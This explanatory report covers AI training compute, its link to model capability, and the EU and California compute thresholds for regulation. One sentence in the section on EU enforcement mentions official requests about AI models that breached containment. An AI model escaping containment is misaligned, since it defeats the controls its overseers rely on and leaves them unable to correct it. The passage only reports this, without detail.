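Serving users takes another large part of the fleet. OpenAI spent about $1.8 billion on serving in 2024, and counting that, final training runs made up 7% of its total compute spending. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), the company split its compute about evenly between research and serving in 2025. If final runs still received 9.6% of the research half, they used about 5% of the fleet.

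Developers also run their own models to write code, carry out experiments and produce training data. This work is inference, but it uses chips that could otherwise be used for training. None of these estimates separates it from other research, so outsiders can't tell how much of the fleet it uses.

Some chips contribute nothing to their owner's training. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that SpaceXAI has rented Anthropic all of Colossus 1, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents. About half of Google's machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, and Meta uses many of its chips to recommend posts and advertisements. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips in Inner Mongolia, but TechNode (2026) reports that the company intends to use them only to answer users.

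Other chips are not running yet. Companies had bought about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025, but Epoch estimates that only 12 to 16 million were in operation, depending on how long installation takes. *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center* (James, 2026) describes a site that was complete in July 2026 but only partly switched on.

### A site with a million H100-equivalents

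Suppose a developer uses a site with a million H100-equivalents for one run of 100 days, with 16-bit arithmetic at 30% utilisation. The result is

10⁶ × (9.89 × 10¹⁴) × 0.3 × (8.64 × 10⁶ seconds) ≈ 2.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP,

about five times the compute of Grok 4, the largest known run. The next table replaces the assumptions one at a time with less generous ones, using Beam's figures for utilisation and running time.

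| Assumption | Training compute after 100 days |
|---|---|
| A million H100-equivalents at 30% utilisation | 2.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
| The chips are 400,000 GB300s, at their own 16-bit peak | 2.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
| Utilisation is 18% | 1.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
| Training runs 77% of the time | 1.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
| The run gets half the site | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |

Ordinary losses and one other large user are therefore enough to account for the gap. A better-organised developer would get more training from the same chips, and 8-bit arithmetic could raise the total further. Reinforcement learning would lower it because it uses chips less efficiently. Reflection used about 294,000 chip-days for Beam's main reinforcement learning campaign, more than twice the 135,000 it used for pre-training.

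Calculating from a whole company's fleet gives a similar number. OpenAI had an average of roughly 900,000 H100-equivalents during 2025, if its fleet grew steadily from 386,000 to 1.74 million. If 5% of that capacity went to final training runs at 30% utilisation, those runs would total about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP for the year, slightly less than Grok 4 alone used. The 5% is based on 2024 spending, so this is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, but it shows how a company with more than a million H100-equivalents can release models without setting a record for training compute.

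Timing also explains part of the gap. Grok 4 dates from July 2025, and no single site had a million H100-equivalents until about June 2026. A 100-day run that began then would have ended in September, and the model would still have needed further training and testing before release. Larger runs may also have finished without outsiders being able to estimate their size.

Developers may also choose a smaller run. Epoch AI argues that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, although OpenAI's research compute budget was growing from about $5 billion to a projected $9 billion. Scaling up the newer post-training methods would have taken more time, and OpenAI was under pressure to release a model.

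## How much capability does a given amount of training compute buy?

Ten times as much training compute reliably produces a better model when the methods stay the same. Compute predicts capability much less well across developers and years, because methods and data improve several-fold a year and some companies use them better than others. Scores also depend on how much computing a model does while it answers and on the software around it, so the same trained model can get a mediocre or nearly perfect score on the same test.

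### The evidence that compute matters

Scaling laws describe how a model's loss falls as training grows. Under OpenAI's 2020 law, each tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by about 11%.

Test scores also rise with training compute. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam. After adjusting for release date and developer, it found that ten times the compute multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2. That would raise a score of 50% to 69%, and a score of 80% to 90%.

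Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of the best models' performance to compute. That share may be too high, because their figure for compute growth looks too large. They put the rise in the top models' compute at nearly 5,000-fold, apparently from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5. Llama 2 70B trained on 2 trillion tokens, which takes 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP at the usual six FLOP per parameter per token. A 5,000-fold increase would give GPT-4.5 eight times the compute estimated for Grok 4. Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4.5's cluster and training time implies only 0.9–4.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP at 30% utilisation, or 110 to 500 times Llama 2 70B's compute. Even the low end of that range is far more than the 7.5-fold gain that Mertens and colleagues attribute to methods shared across the industry.

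At the end of 2026, the companies with the most compute also have the most capable models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra top the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, often come from Chinese companies with less compute. According to Epoch AI, they have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. Compute is not the only reason for the lead, because rich companies can also pay for better researchers and data.

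### Where the order fails

GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, including coding and search, but very likely used less training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Developers had typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. The methods behind reasoning models then made extra post-training much more effective. Epoch roughly estimates that these methods let a developer reach the same performance with a tenth of the pre-training compute. In its illustration, a developer spending $2 million on post-training could use the new methods to cut pre-training spending from $200 million to $20 million without losing performance.

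OpenAI didn't have time to apply the same methods to GPT-4.5 itself, because Anthropic's models were ahead at coding, and suitable training tasks were scarce. A much larger pre-training run was also impractical. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI estimates that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would have used about half of OpenAI's GPUs for three months.

#### The forecast for GPT-6

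Epoch expected GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-4.5, because post-training had grown so large that scaling it further would soon raise the whole training budget. GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI described the model's training run as its largest ever, using more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas. Epoch's forecast was right if "largest" refers to compute.

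OpenAI gave no FLOP figure for Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, would not discuss the model's architecture in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. If the chips were GB300s running at the steady speed that Reflection achieved, 100,000 of them would need about four months to match Grok 4's training compute. Astra may therefore be OpenAI's largest training run but not the largest in the world.

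The next table compares Astra with OpenAI's previous model and with its main rival at the time. The first row comes from Epoch AI's *AI software progress* and the rest from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 162 | 166 | 164 |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 60.9 | 61.2 | 65.7 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, research-level mathematics | 83.0% | 97.6% | 87.8% |
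| Terminal-Bench Science | 22.4% | 64.6% | 52.6% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | – | 57.2% | 65.0% |

Astra nearly tripled its predecessor's score on one science benchmark, but its score on a broad index was almost the same. The apparent gain from the extra compute therefore depends on which measure is used. The table also lacks a compute figure for Fable 5.1, so it can't show whether Anthropic achieved more capability with less compute.

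#### Grok 4 and other large models

Grok 4 is a clearer exception. It is the largest training run outsiders have estimated, yet Transformer reports that it was not markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University thinks xAI tried to "brute force" a result by spending money on compute where its rivals worked on algorithms. However, estimates of Grok 4's compute range from about 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP. If the low estimate is right, Grok 4 used no more compute than GPT-4.5 probably did, which would make it less of an exception.

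In the past, the largest models were often not the most capable. In the two and a half years after GPT-4's release, most of the best models used less than three times its training compute, even though the compute used in the largest training runs was growing about fivefold a year. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more than three times GPT-4's compute but did not clearly beat its competitors.

### Effective compute

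Better methods let a developer reach the same capability with less arithmetic. Researchers express this as

**effective compute = efficiency gain × training compute**

If new methods need only a tenth of the compute for the same result, a 10²⁵ FLOP run that uses them has an effective compute of 10²⁶ FLOP, relative to the old methods. A smaller run with better methods can therefore outperform a larger one, as GPT-5's did.

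Estimates of the yearly gain vary widely, partly because they measure different things. *The Price of Progress* (2025) starts from the falling prices of open models and removes the effect of cheaper hardware. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) uses experiments that compare old and new designs. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) quotes a guess by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews the published estimates and gives a best guess that includes post-training. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), tracks the least compute any model has used to reach each level of capability.

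| Source | Basis | Efficiency gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | Experiments, extrapolated to 10²³ FLOP | 2.2× |
| *The Price of Progress* | Prices of open models | about 3× |
| Mertens and colleagues | Methods shared by all developers | about 3.5× |
| Amodei | Guess in 2025 | about 4× |
| Epoch AI | Best guess, with an 80% range | 10× (2–50×) |
| MIRI | Cheapest model at each level | about 60× |

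The figure for Mertens and colleagues is their 7.5-fold gain spread over the about 19 months between the middle of their first period and the middle of their last. MIRI's figure is so high partly because it is for developers catching up to a level that others have already reached. They can copy the others' methods and learn from their models, which a developer at the frontier cannot do.

All these estimates are fragile. Epoch, for example, assumed in an earlier model that all developers had equally good methods at any given time. According to a critic whom Epoch cites, dropping that assumption could lower the estimated growth rate by a factor of up to nine.

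#### Does the gain depend on scale?

The formula for effective compute assumes that a better method is worth the same factor at every size. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) relates capability to compute with a straight line:

**capability = *k* × log(compute) + *b***

An improvement that raises *b* shifts the whole line up and saves every developer the same share of compute. One that raises *k* makes the line steeper, so it helps large runs more. Suppose a new method makes the line 10% steeper and the old and new lines cross at 10²⁰ FLOP. Matching a run that uses the new method would take 1.6 times as much compute with the old method at 10²² FLOP, and 4 times as much at 10²⁶.

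*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, gains a larger advantage over the older LSTM as training compute grows. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extrapolated to 10²³ FLOP, the total gain from all the improvements studied exceeds 20,000-fold, and most of it comes from the transformer and from a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. On this account, much of the apparently steady progress in algorithms came from a few old ideas that became more valuable as developers scaled up, and small developers gained far less from them.

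Epoch AI finds the result suggestive but not conclusive. The experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the largest gain is extrapolated across five orders of magnitude. Capabilities also improved in the year before Epoch's February 2026 review, even though training compute grew little, which is hard to explain if progress depends mainly on scale.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats scale dependence as settled and considers an extreme case in which better algorithms help only if the developer has enough compute to exploit them. In that case, capabilities would advance little until the developer got more chips, even if AI systems took over AI research and quickly found much better algorithms.

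### Better data

A gain of 10× a year implies a millionfold improvement in the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. The two models' designs don't look different enough to explain that, and Epoch AI attributes much of the gain to data. Developers have moved from raw web pages to carefully filtered and often synthetic text aimed at the tasks they care about. They also spend billions of dollars a year on data, including environments for reinforcement learning.

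Some of this apparent efficiency comes from compute that the usual calculation, six times the parameters times the tokens, leaves out. Mertens and colleagues estimate that Microsoft gets 60 times as much from its compute as small developers do, compared with 2.3 times for DeepSeek. Microsoft's Phi models are known for being trained on synthetic text. The calculation counts the compute used to train a model on that text, but not the compute used to generate the text with a larger model.

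A distilled model's training compute leaves out the compute used to train its teacher, which can be far larger. DistilBERT, an early demonstration of distillation, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the teacher's training compute, but it could not have existed without the teacher.

### Learning from stronger models

Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger one, also helps developers with little compute catch up. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* considers whether such developers can make up a tenfold disadvantage. They and their rivals can all invent better methods and copy each other's published or leaked ones, but the rivals have more chips for experiments. Distillation, by contrast, mostly helps whoever is behind.

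About 4 billion tokens of text are enough to distill much of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning ability into a smaller model. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, while distilled models with 32 billion, 7 billion and 1.5 billion parameters scored 72.6%, 55.5% and 28.9%, respectively, so a model can be too small to benefit fully. Distilled models may also do better on popular benchmarks than in general use. Epoch guesses that distillation narrows a tenfold compute gap several-fold without closing it. A developer that uses distillation probably still needs its own large-scale reinforcement learning to match the leaders on long tasks.

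Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs without permission. It says MiniMax alone extracted over 13 million exchanges. Epoch thinks MiniMax may have obtained about 100 billion tokens this way, or roughly 7,700 per exchange. That would be 25 times the amount needed to distil R1. Anthropic competes with these companies, and the number of exchanges doesn't show how much they improved MiniMax's models.

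#### How far behind?

DeepSeek estimates in *DeepSeek-V4* that V4 trails the best models by three to six months, though ChinaTalk thought the gap felt larger. Even six months is surprisingly short, because V4-Pro's pre-training used only about a fiftieth of Grok 4's compute. Suppose the leaders' training compute grows fivefold a year and their methods improve tenfold, so that their effective compute grows 50-fold. A developer with the same methods and a fiftieth of the compute would then be a year behind. If methods improve only threefold a year, it would be 17 months behind. Either DeepSeek gets unusually high performance from its compute, or the models it compared V4 with used much less compute than Grok 4.

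Estimates of China's lag also vary with the task. Amodei said in May 2026 that China was 6 to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later Moonshot released a model that rivalled Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on key benchmarks, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026).

SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* describes the gap as cyclical. A leading company jumps ahead with a new approach, such as reasoning or agents, and the others catch up as they work out how it was done. Secrecy can lengthen the cycle. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) says proprietary methods could considerably slow developers with little compute, but predicts that these developers will keep catching up in the long run as long as some improvements spread.

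### Compute spent at use

Training compute excludes the compute used at inference, when a model can reason for longer or attempt a problem several times and choose the best result. Ord's comparison, discussed earlier, suggests that more inference can raise scores as much as a far larger increase in reinforcement learning. Capability also depends on the software that runs the model, which determines what the model can remember and which tools it can use.

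ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the player must work out. In the standard set-up, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. An alternative set-up, adapted to each developer's models, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and summarises long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores and total costs for the September model at different levels of reasoning effort.

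| Reasoning effort | Standard set-up | Adapted set-up |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $49,800 | 96.7%, $23,500 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,200 | 98.0%, $21,300 |
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,100 | 98.4%, $19,300 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,700 | 99.9%, $18,800 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,300 | 98.4%, $18,100 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,100 | 98.6%, $17,300 |

In the standard set-up, raising Astra's effort from low to maximum more than tripled its score and cut the cost by almost a third. In the adapted set-up, Astra solved nearly everything at every effort level. Lost memory apparently explains most of its weaker performance in the standard set-up, and neither more training nor more thinking per move fully made up for it.

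The adapted runs were also about 3.7 times as fast, and used 49% fewer tokens on the 167 combinations of game and effort level that Astra solved with both set-ups.

In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders report that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% while the model wrote a sixth as many tokens. They argue that tests should use the settings customers use. ARC Prize replied that a standard set-up without provider-specific settings keeps comparisons fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize now publishes both results. The standard score is better for comparing models under equal conditions, and the adapted one is better for judging what a model can do in practice, so neither is the single correct measure of the capability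 that a given amount of training produced.

### Main driver, or one input among several?

Those who see compute as the main driver of progress can cite Ho's *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which found that better algorithms had contributed less than larger amounts of compute over the preceding decade. On this view, more efficient algorithms multiply what compute can do but rarely replace it, because a company with ten times as many chips can adopt the same improvements. It can also find more of them, since most research compute goes into experiments. Google and OpenAI, which had plenty of compute, developed the transformer, scaling laws and reasoning models. Mertens and colleagues conclude that progress at the frontier may slow significantly if compute stops growing at its past rate.

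The evidence for the other reading is that compute predicts the performance of individual models poorly. It explained only 32% of the variation in scores across all 809 models, and 45% among models from the ten major developers. Even within one company, after adjusting for release date, a model at the 90th percentile of compute efficiency was 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th. Data, training tasks, access to a strong teacher model and test settings can all decide which of two models is better, and a developer that neglects them can waste a very large training run.

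Much of the disagreement comes from not specifying the size of the compute gap. A 41-fold difference in efficiency can easily outweigh a twofold or tenfold difference in compute, which is why GPT-5 could overtake GPT-4.5, but it is much less likely to outweigh a thousandfold difference. Compute is therefore a weak guide to ranking the leading models of a single year. It is still the strongest single factor in explaining how models improved over a decade, though its contribution is hard to separate from that of algorithms because the benefit of some algorithms depends on scale.

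Controlled experiments could settle part of this question. Researchers would train models with old and new recipes at several sizes, well above 10¹⁸ FLOP, varying the data and the post-training separately. They would then test every model with the same software and the same limit on reasoning. If each improvement reduced the compute needed by the same share at every size, efficiency gains would act as a simple multiplier on compute. If the reductions grew with size, much of the progress now attributed to better methods would be due to scale.

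For commercial models, the comparison would need figures that include the compute used for reinforcement learning and for the teacher models that generated synthetic training text. Even stronger evidence would be a developer with a tenth of its rivals' total compute taking and holding the lead on new kinds of tasks, without a stronger model to learn from.

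## What can regulators and other outsiders infer from compute figures?

Regulators can use compute figures to identify which models deserve a closer look, but not to determine how dangerous those models are. The European Union and California both use training compute to decide which developers have extra duties. Their rules are easy to apply to one large pre-training run but much harder to apply to reinforcement learning or distillation. Outsiders without access to company records can estimate a site's computing capacity, but they usually can't determine which models were trained there.

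### Why the laws count operations

A regulator that wants to act before a model's release needs a measure that is available before the model is trained, which rules out test scores. Training compute is available by then because a developer has to reserve chips in advance and so knows roughly how much arithmetic the run will take. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) also give a practical reason for using compute. It combines the size of a model and the amount of its training data, so one threshold can replace two. The Commission calls compute an imperfect proxy for capability but the most suitable one at present.

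High thresholds also spare small developers. A pre-training run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $120 million to $560 million at the prices and utilisation that Denain and Wu assume. According to a statement in a California Legislature analysis of the state's bill, the companies the bill covers spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training.

### The two thresholds

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Such a model counts as having systemic risk, and its developer must assess and reduce that risk, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. Training compute above 10²³ FLOP is only an indication that a model is general-purpose. For example, a model that used 10²⁴ FLOP but can only transcribe speech does not qualify.

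The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing 10²⁵ FLOP, or of learning that the model will pass it, which can be before training starts. The developer may argue that the model is not among the most advanced, but it bears the burden of proof and its duties continue in the meantime. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

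These duties have applied since August 2025, although models already on the market then have until August 2027. On 2 August 2026, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission gained the power to demand information, test models and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Its AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to the lawyer Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, from late November, describes later requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about models that breached containment, which no compute figure could have shown.

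California's SB 53, signed in September 2025 and in effect since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* describes it as the first state law specifically on the safety and transparency of frontier AI. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the law applies to anyone who has trained such a model or started to, and it places further duties on companies with annual revenue above $500 million. For the EU rules to apply, a model must reach the European market, though using it internally can be enough if a service to others depends on it.

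### What goes into the total

The Commission's general rule is to count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. According to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), California's total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification.

| Compute used for | EU guidelines | SB 53, as Orrick summarises it |
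|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Counts | Counts |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counts | Counts |
| Generating private synthetic data, including discarded samples | Counts | Not mentioned |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | Need not count | Not mentioned |
| Failed experiments and exploratory research | Need not count | Not mentioned |
| Training a teacher model for distillation | Need not count | Not mentioned |
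| Training a reward model | Need not count | Not mentioned |

The Commission's compute total excludes experiments that improve a model only through what people learn from them, so it omits most of a developer's research compute.

Suppose a company pre-trains a model with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and then uses 4 × 10²⁴ on further training:

(8 × 10²⁴) + (4 × 10²⁴) = 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The total exceeds the EU threshold, although neither part does on its own. If the company planned both parts from the start, it has to notify the Commission before pre-training begins.

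The guidelines allow an error of 30% either way, so a reported 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP could be anything from 8.4 × 10²⁴ to 1.56 × 10²⁵. By the rule of thumb, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pre-training used 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 3% below the 10²⁵ threshold. The rule leaves out attention, which could make up much of that difference even before post-training is counted.

#### When another company does the further training

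Under the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model normally takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. In the example, the further training uses 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, half of the original compute, so a separate company doing it would be responsible for the modified model.

If it used only 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the combined total would still be 1.05 × 10²⁵, but the modification would use only 31% as much compute as the original. On a literal reading, the model would pass the threshold without either company having to notify anyone. The one-third rule is only indicative, though, and the Commission could still designate the model.

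The rule also gives an odd result when the second company can't find out or estimate the original figure. For a model without systemic risk, the limit then becomes a third of 10²³ FLOP, which is 80 times lower than a third of the 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP in the example.

Cursor's Composer 2.5 would be well over the one-third threshold, since Cursor's own training took about 5.7 times the compute of the original model. Even if that figure refers to chip-hours, and Cursor's training ran at a third of the utilisation of the original pre-training, Cursor would still have used about 1.9 times as many FLOP.

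### Why reinforcement learning is hard to count

The guidelines let a developer estimate compute by multiplying its number of chips by the time they run, their peak rate and their average utilisation, much like the earlier calculation for Beam. This works well when one cluster runs one job at a steady speed, but utilisation in reinforcement learning is lower and less certain. The table uses the 16-bit peak rate and adds 10 million H100-hours of reinforcement learning, or 10,000 chips for six weeks, to the example's 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP of pre-training.

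| Average utilisation | Reinforcement learning | Total | Over 10²⁵? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP | 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP | No |
| 5% | 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 9.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP | No |
| 10% | 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 1.16 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Yes |
| 20% | 7.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 1.51 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Yes |

An outsider who knew the exact number of chip-hours still could not tell whether this model had passed the threshold.

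The developer can get a better estimate by counting tokens, which the guidelines also allow. Suppose the model has 50 billion active weights, generates 12 trillion tokens of rollouts and trains on half of those tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, generation takes 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the updates take 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The result here depends on which tokens count. The updates alone take 9.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Including generation of the rollouts that the trainer used raises the total to 1.04 × 10²⁵, and including the discarded rollouts raises it to 1.1 × 10²⁵. The guidelines don't mention rollouts by name, but rollouts are privately generated training data, and the Commission counts discarded samples of such data too. The most natural reading of the guidelines therefore gives the highest total.

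Even the developer may not have complete records of the compute used to train a model. A partner company generated rollouts for Composer 2 on its own clusters, and other training systems use chips that also serve customers. The trainer's chip-hours would exclude this work, while the total chip-hours of the shared machines would include work unrelated to training. The company responsible for the model needs token counts from every service that contributed. It also has to keep counting after release, because EU rules count later training by the same developer as part of the same model.

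### How should a distilled model count?

Suppose a model the size of DeepSeek-V4-Pro generates a trillion tokens of private text, and a student model with 5 billion active weights trains on it. The student's compute total depends almost entirely on how much of the teacher's compute the total includes.

| What the total includes | Training compute |
|---|---|
| The student's own training | 3 × 10²² FLOP |
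| Also generating the text | 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Also pre-training the teacher | 9.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

For the systemic-risk threshold, the guidelines lead to the middle figure. If the text were public, the lowest figure would apply.

Not all lawyers read the guidelines this way. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) says that smaller variants inherit the compute of the original model. That is hard to reconcile with the annex, which lists the training of parent models among the compute developers need not count. But the guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

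A distilled model's compute figure can mislead whether or not it includes the teacher's training. If it does, every small student of a frontier model would pass the threshold, even one like the smallest student of DeepSeek-R1, which did far worse than R1 on AIME. If it doesn't, a model like R1's 32-billion-weight student, which came close to its teacher, looks much less capable than it is.

The exception also treats similar training methods differently. If the specialists that DeepSeek distilled into V4 count as parent models, V4's total excludes the compute used for their reinforcement learning. Had DeepSeek merged the specialists' weights instead, as the K2-Horizon team did with its own, the guidelines would have included the compute used to train them. A developer near the threshold could therefore lower its reported figure by choosing distillation over merging, without making the model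 less capable.

### How many models pass the thresholds

By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly disclosed models at or above 10²⁵ FLOP and another 22 that it could not rule out. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives three scenarios for how many notable models, such as those with state-of-the-art results or wide use, will exceed 10²⁶ FLOP.

| Scenario | Above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 | By 2030 |
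|---|---|---|
| Conservative | about 10 | 61 |
| Median | about 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive | about 80 | 528 |

The forecast may understate how many models a regulator faces, because Epoch counts a pre-trained model and its post-trained variants as one. It also becomes less complete as a threshold falls behind the frontier. In May 2025, at least 324 models had probably passed 10²³ FLOP, but only 156 of them met Epoch's notability criteria.

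Nobody outside the companies can properly check the forecast for 2027, because many recent models have no published compute figures. For some of these models, Epoch estimates compute from benchmark scores, using models with known compute as a guide. In tests on models with known compute, the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. DeepSeek-V2, for example, used 1.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but the estimate from its scores was 4.6 × 10²⁴.

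An error of that size matters near a threshold. Epoch's list puts GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, below California's threshold, while the estimates of its cluster and training time discussed earlier imply 0.9–4.2 × 10²⁶. Epoch does not apply the benchmark method to reasoning models, the kind regulators now most need to identify, because they also use extra compute while answering.

### A filter or a measure of risk?

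Supporters of thresholds mostly defend them as a filter. The Commission treats 10²⁵ FLOP as a presumption that a developer can challenge, not as proof of danger. If the threshold catches a harmless model, the main consequence is paperwork. The threshold also lets the regulator hear about large models early and ignore the thousands of small ones. The statement in the California analysis makes a similar case for limiting duties to companies with the resources to meet them.

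One objection to fixed thresholds is that they will soon cover too many models. Epoch AI argues that regulators will have to cope with a large number of models or raise the thresholds over time. The Commission can change its figure through a delegated act, which is quicker than passing a new law. California's Department of Technology reviews the state's definitions every year, according to Goodwin, but can only recommend changes to the legislature.

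Another objection is that thresholds miss dangerous models. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) acknowledges that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose a catastrophic risk in future, and that the state may then need more legislation. Such a risk becomes more likely as better methods reduce the compute needed for a given capability every year.

These two objections call for opposite changes, so no single threshold can satisfy both. If the aim is to watch the most advanced models, the threshold should rise with the frontier. The EU definition fits this aim because it compares a model with the most advanced ones of its time. But if the worry is a fixed ability, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, the threshold should fall, because the compute needed for that ability falls as methods improve.

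Compute should not be the only test. The European Commission can designate a model below the EU's compute threshold as posing systemic risk after an alert from its scientific panel, and it can now demand access to models to test them. With these powers, the threshold is defensible as a first filter, provided someone tests the models below it. A regulator that relied on compute alone would probably overlook a capable distilled model, and would have no good way to rank the models above the threshold by risk.

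### What can outsiders see?

Satellite images, permits and company statements show roughly how much power and computing capacity a large site has. In *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), Epoch AI expected Colossus 2 to reach 1.4 million H100-equivalents in 2026, close to the 1.475 million it estimated in November of that year. Epoch also expected Meta's Prometheus to pass a gigawatt of total power in May. In late November, the site was still at about 880 megawatts, including Epoch's usual 30% allowance for cooling and other overheads.

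In late 2025, the 13 big sites that Epoch AI tracked held only about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents delivered worldwide. Chip sales data cover much of the rest, but they identify only the buyer, who may not be the user. SpaceXAI owns Colossus 1, for example, but Anthropic rents all of it.

A site's computing capacity sets an upper limit on the training compute it can supply, and this limit is most informative for small sites. At 40% utilisation with 16-bit arithmetic, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs about 11,000 H100s for nine months. A site with 1,000 H100s could not plausibly complete that run alone, although several such sites could work together.

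For the largest sites, outsiders can infer almost nothing about a particular model from the limit. At 30% utilisation, the whole of Colossus 2 could reach even California's threshold in under three days, so a run that passes either threshold could easily fit among the site's other work. Outsiders cannot tell whether the chips are pre-training one model, running hundreds of experiments, generating rollouts or serving users.

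Outsiders can detect overreported compute more easily than underreported compute. If a company reported more training compute than its chips could have delivered, a regulator could spot the error from capacity alone. If it reported too little, the figure would be within the site's capacity, and the regulator would need job records, token counts and the company's method of calculation to detect the error. The EU notification must include the compute estimate and the method behind it, and the Commission can request further information.
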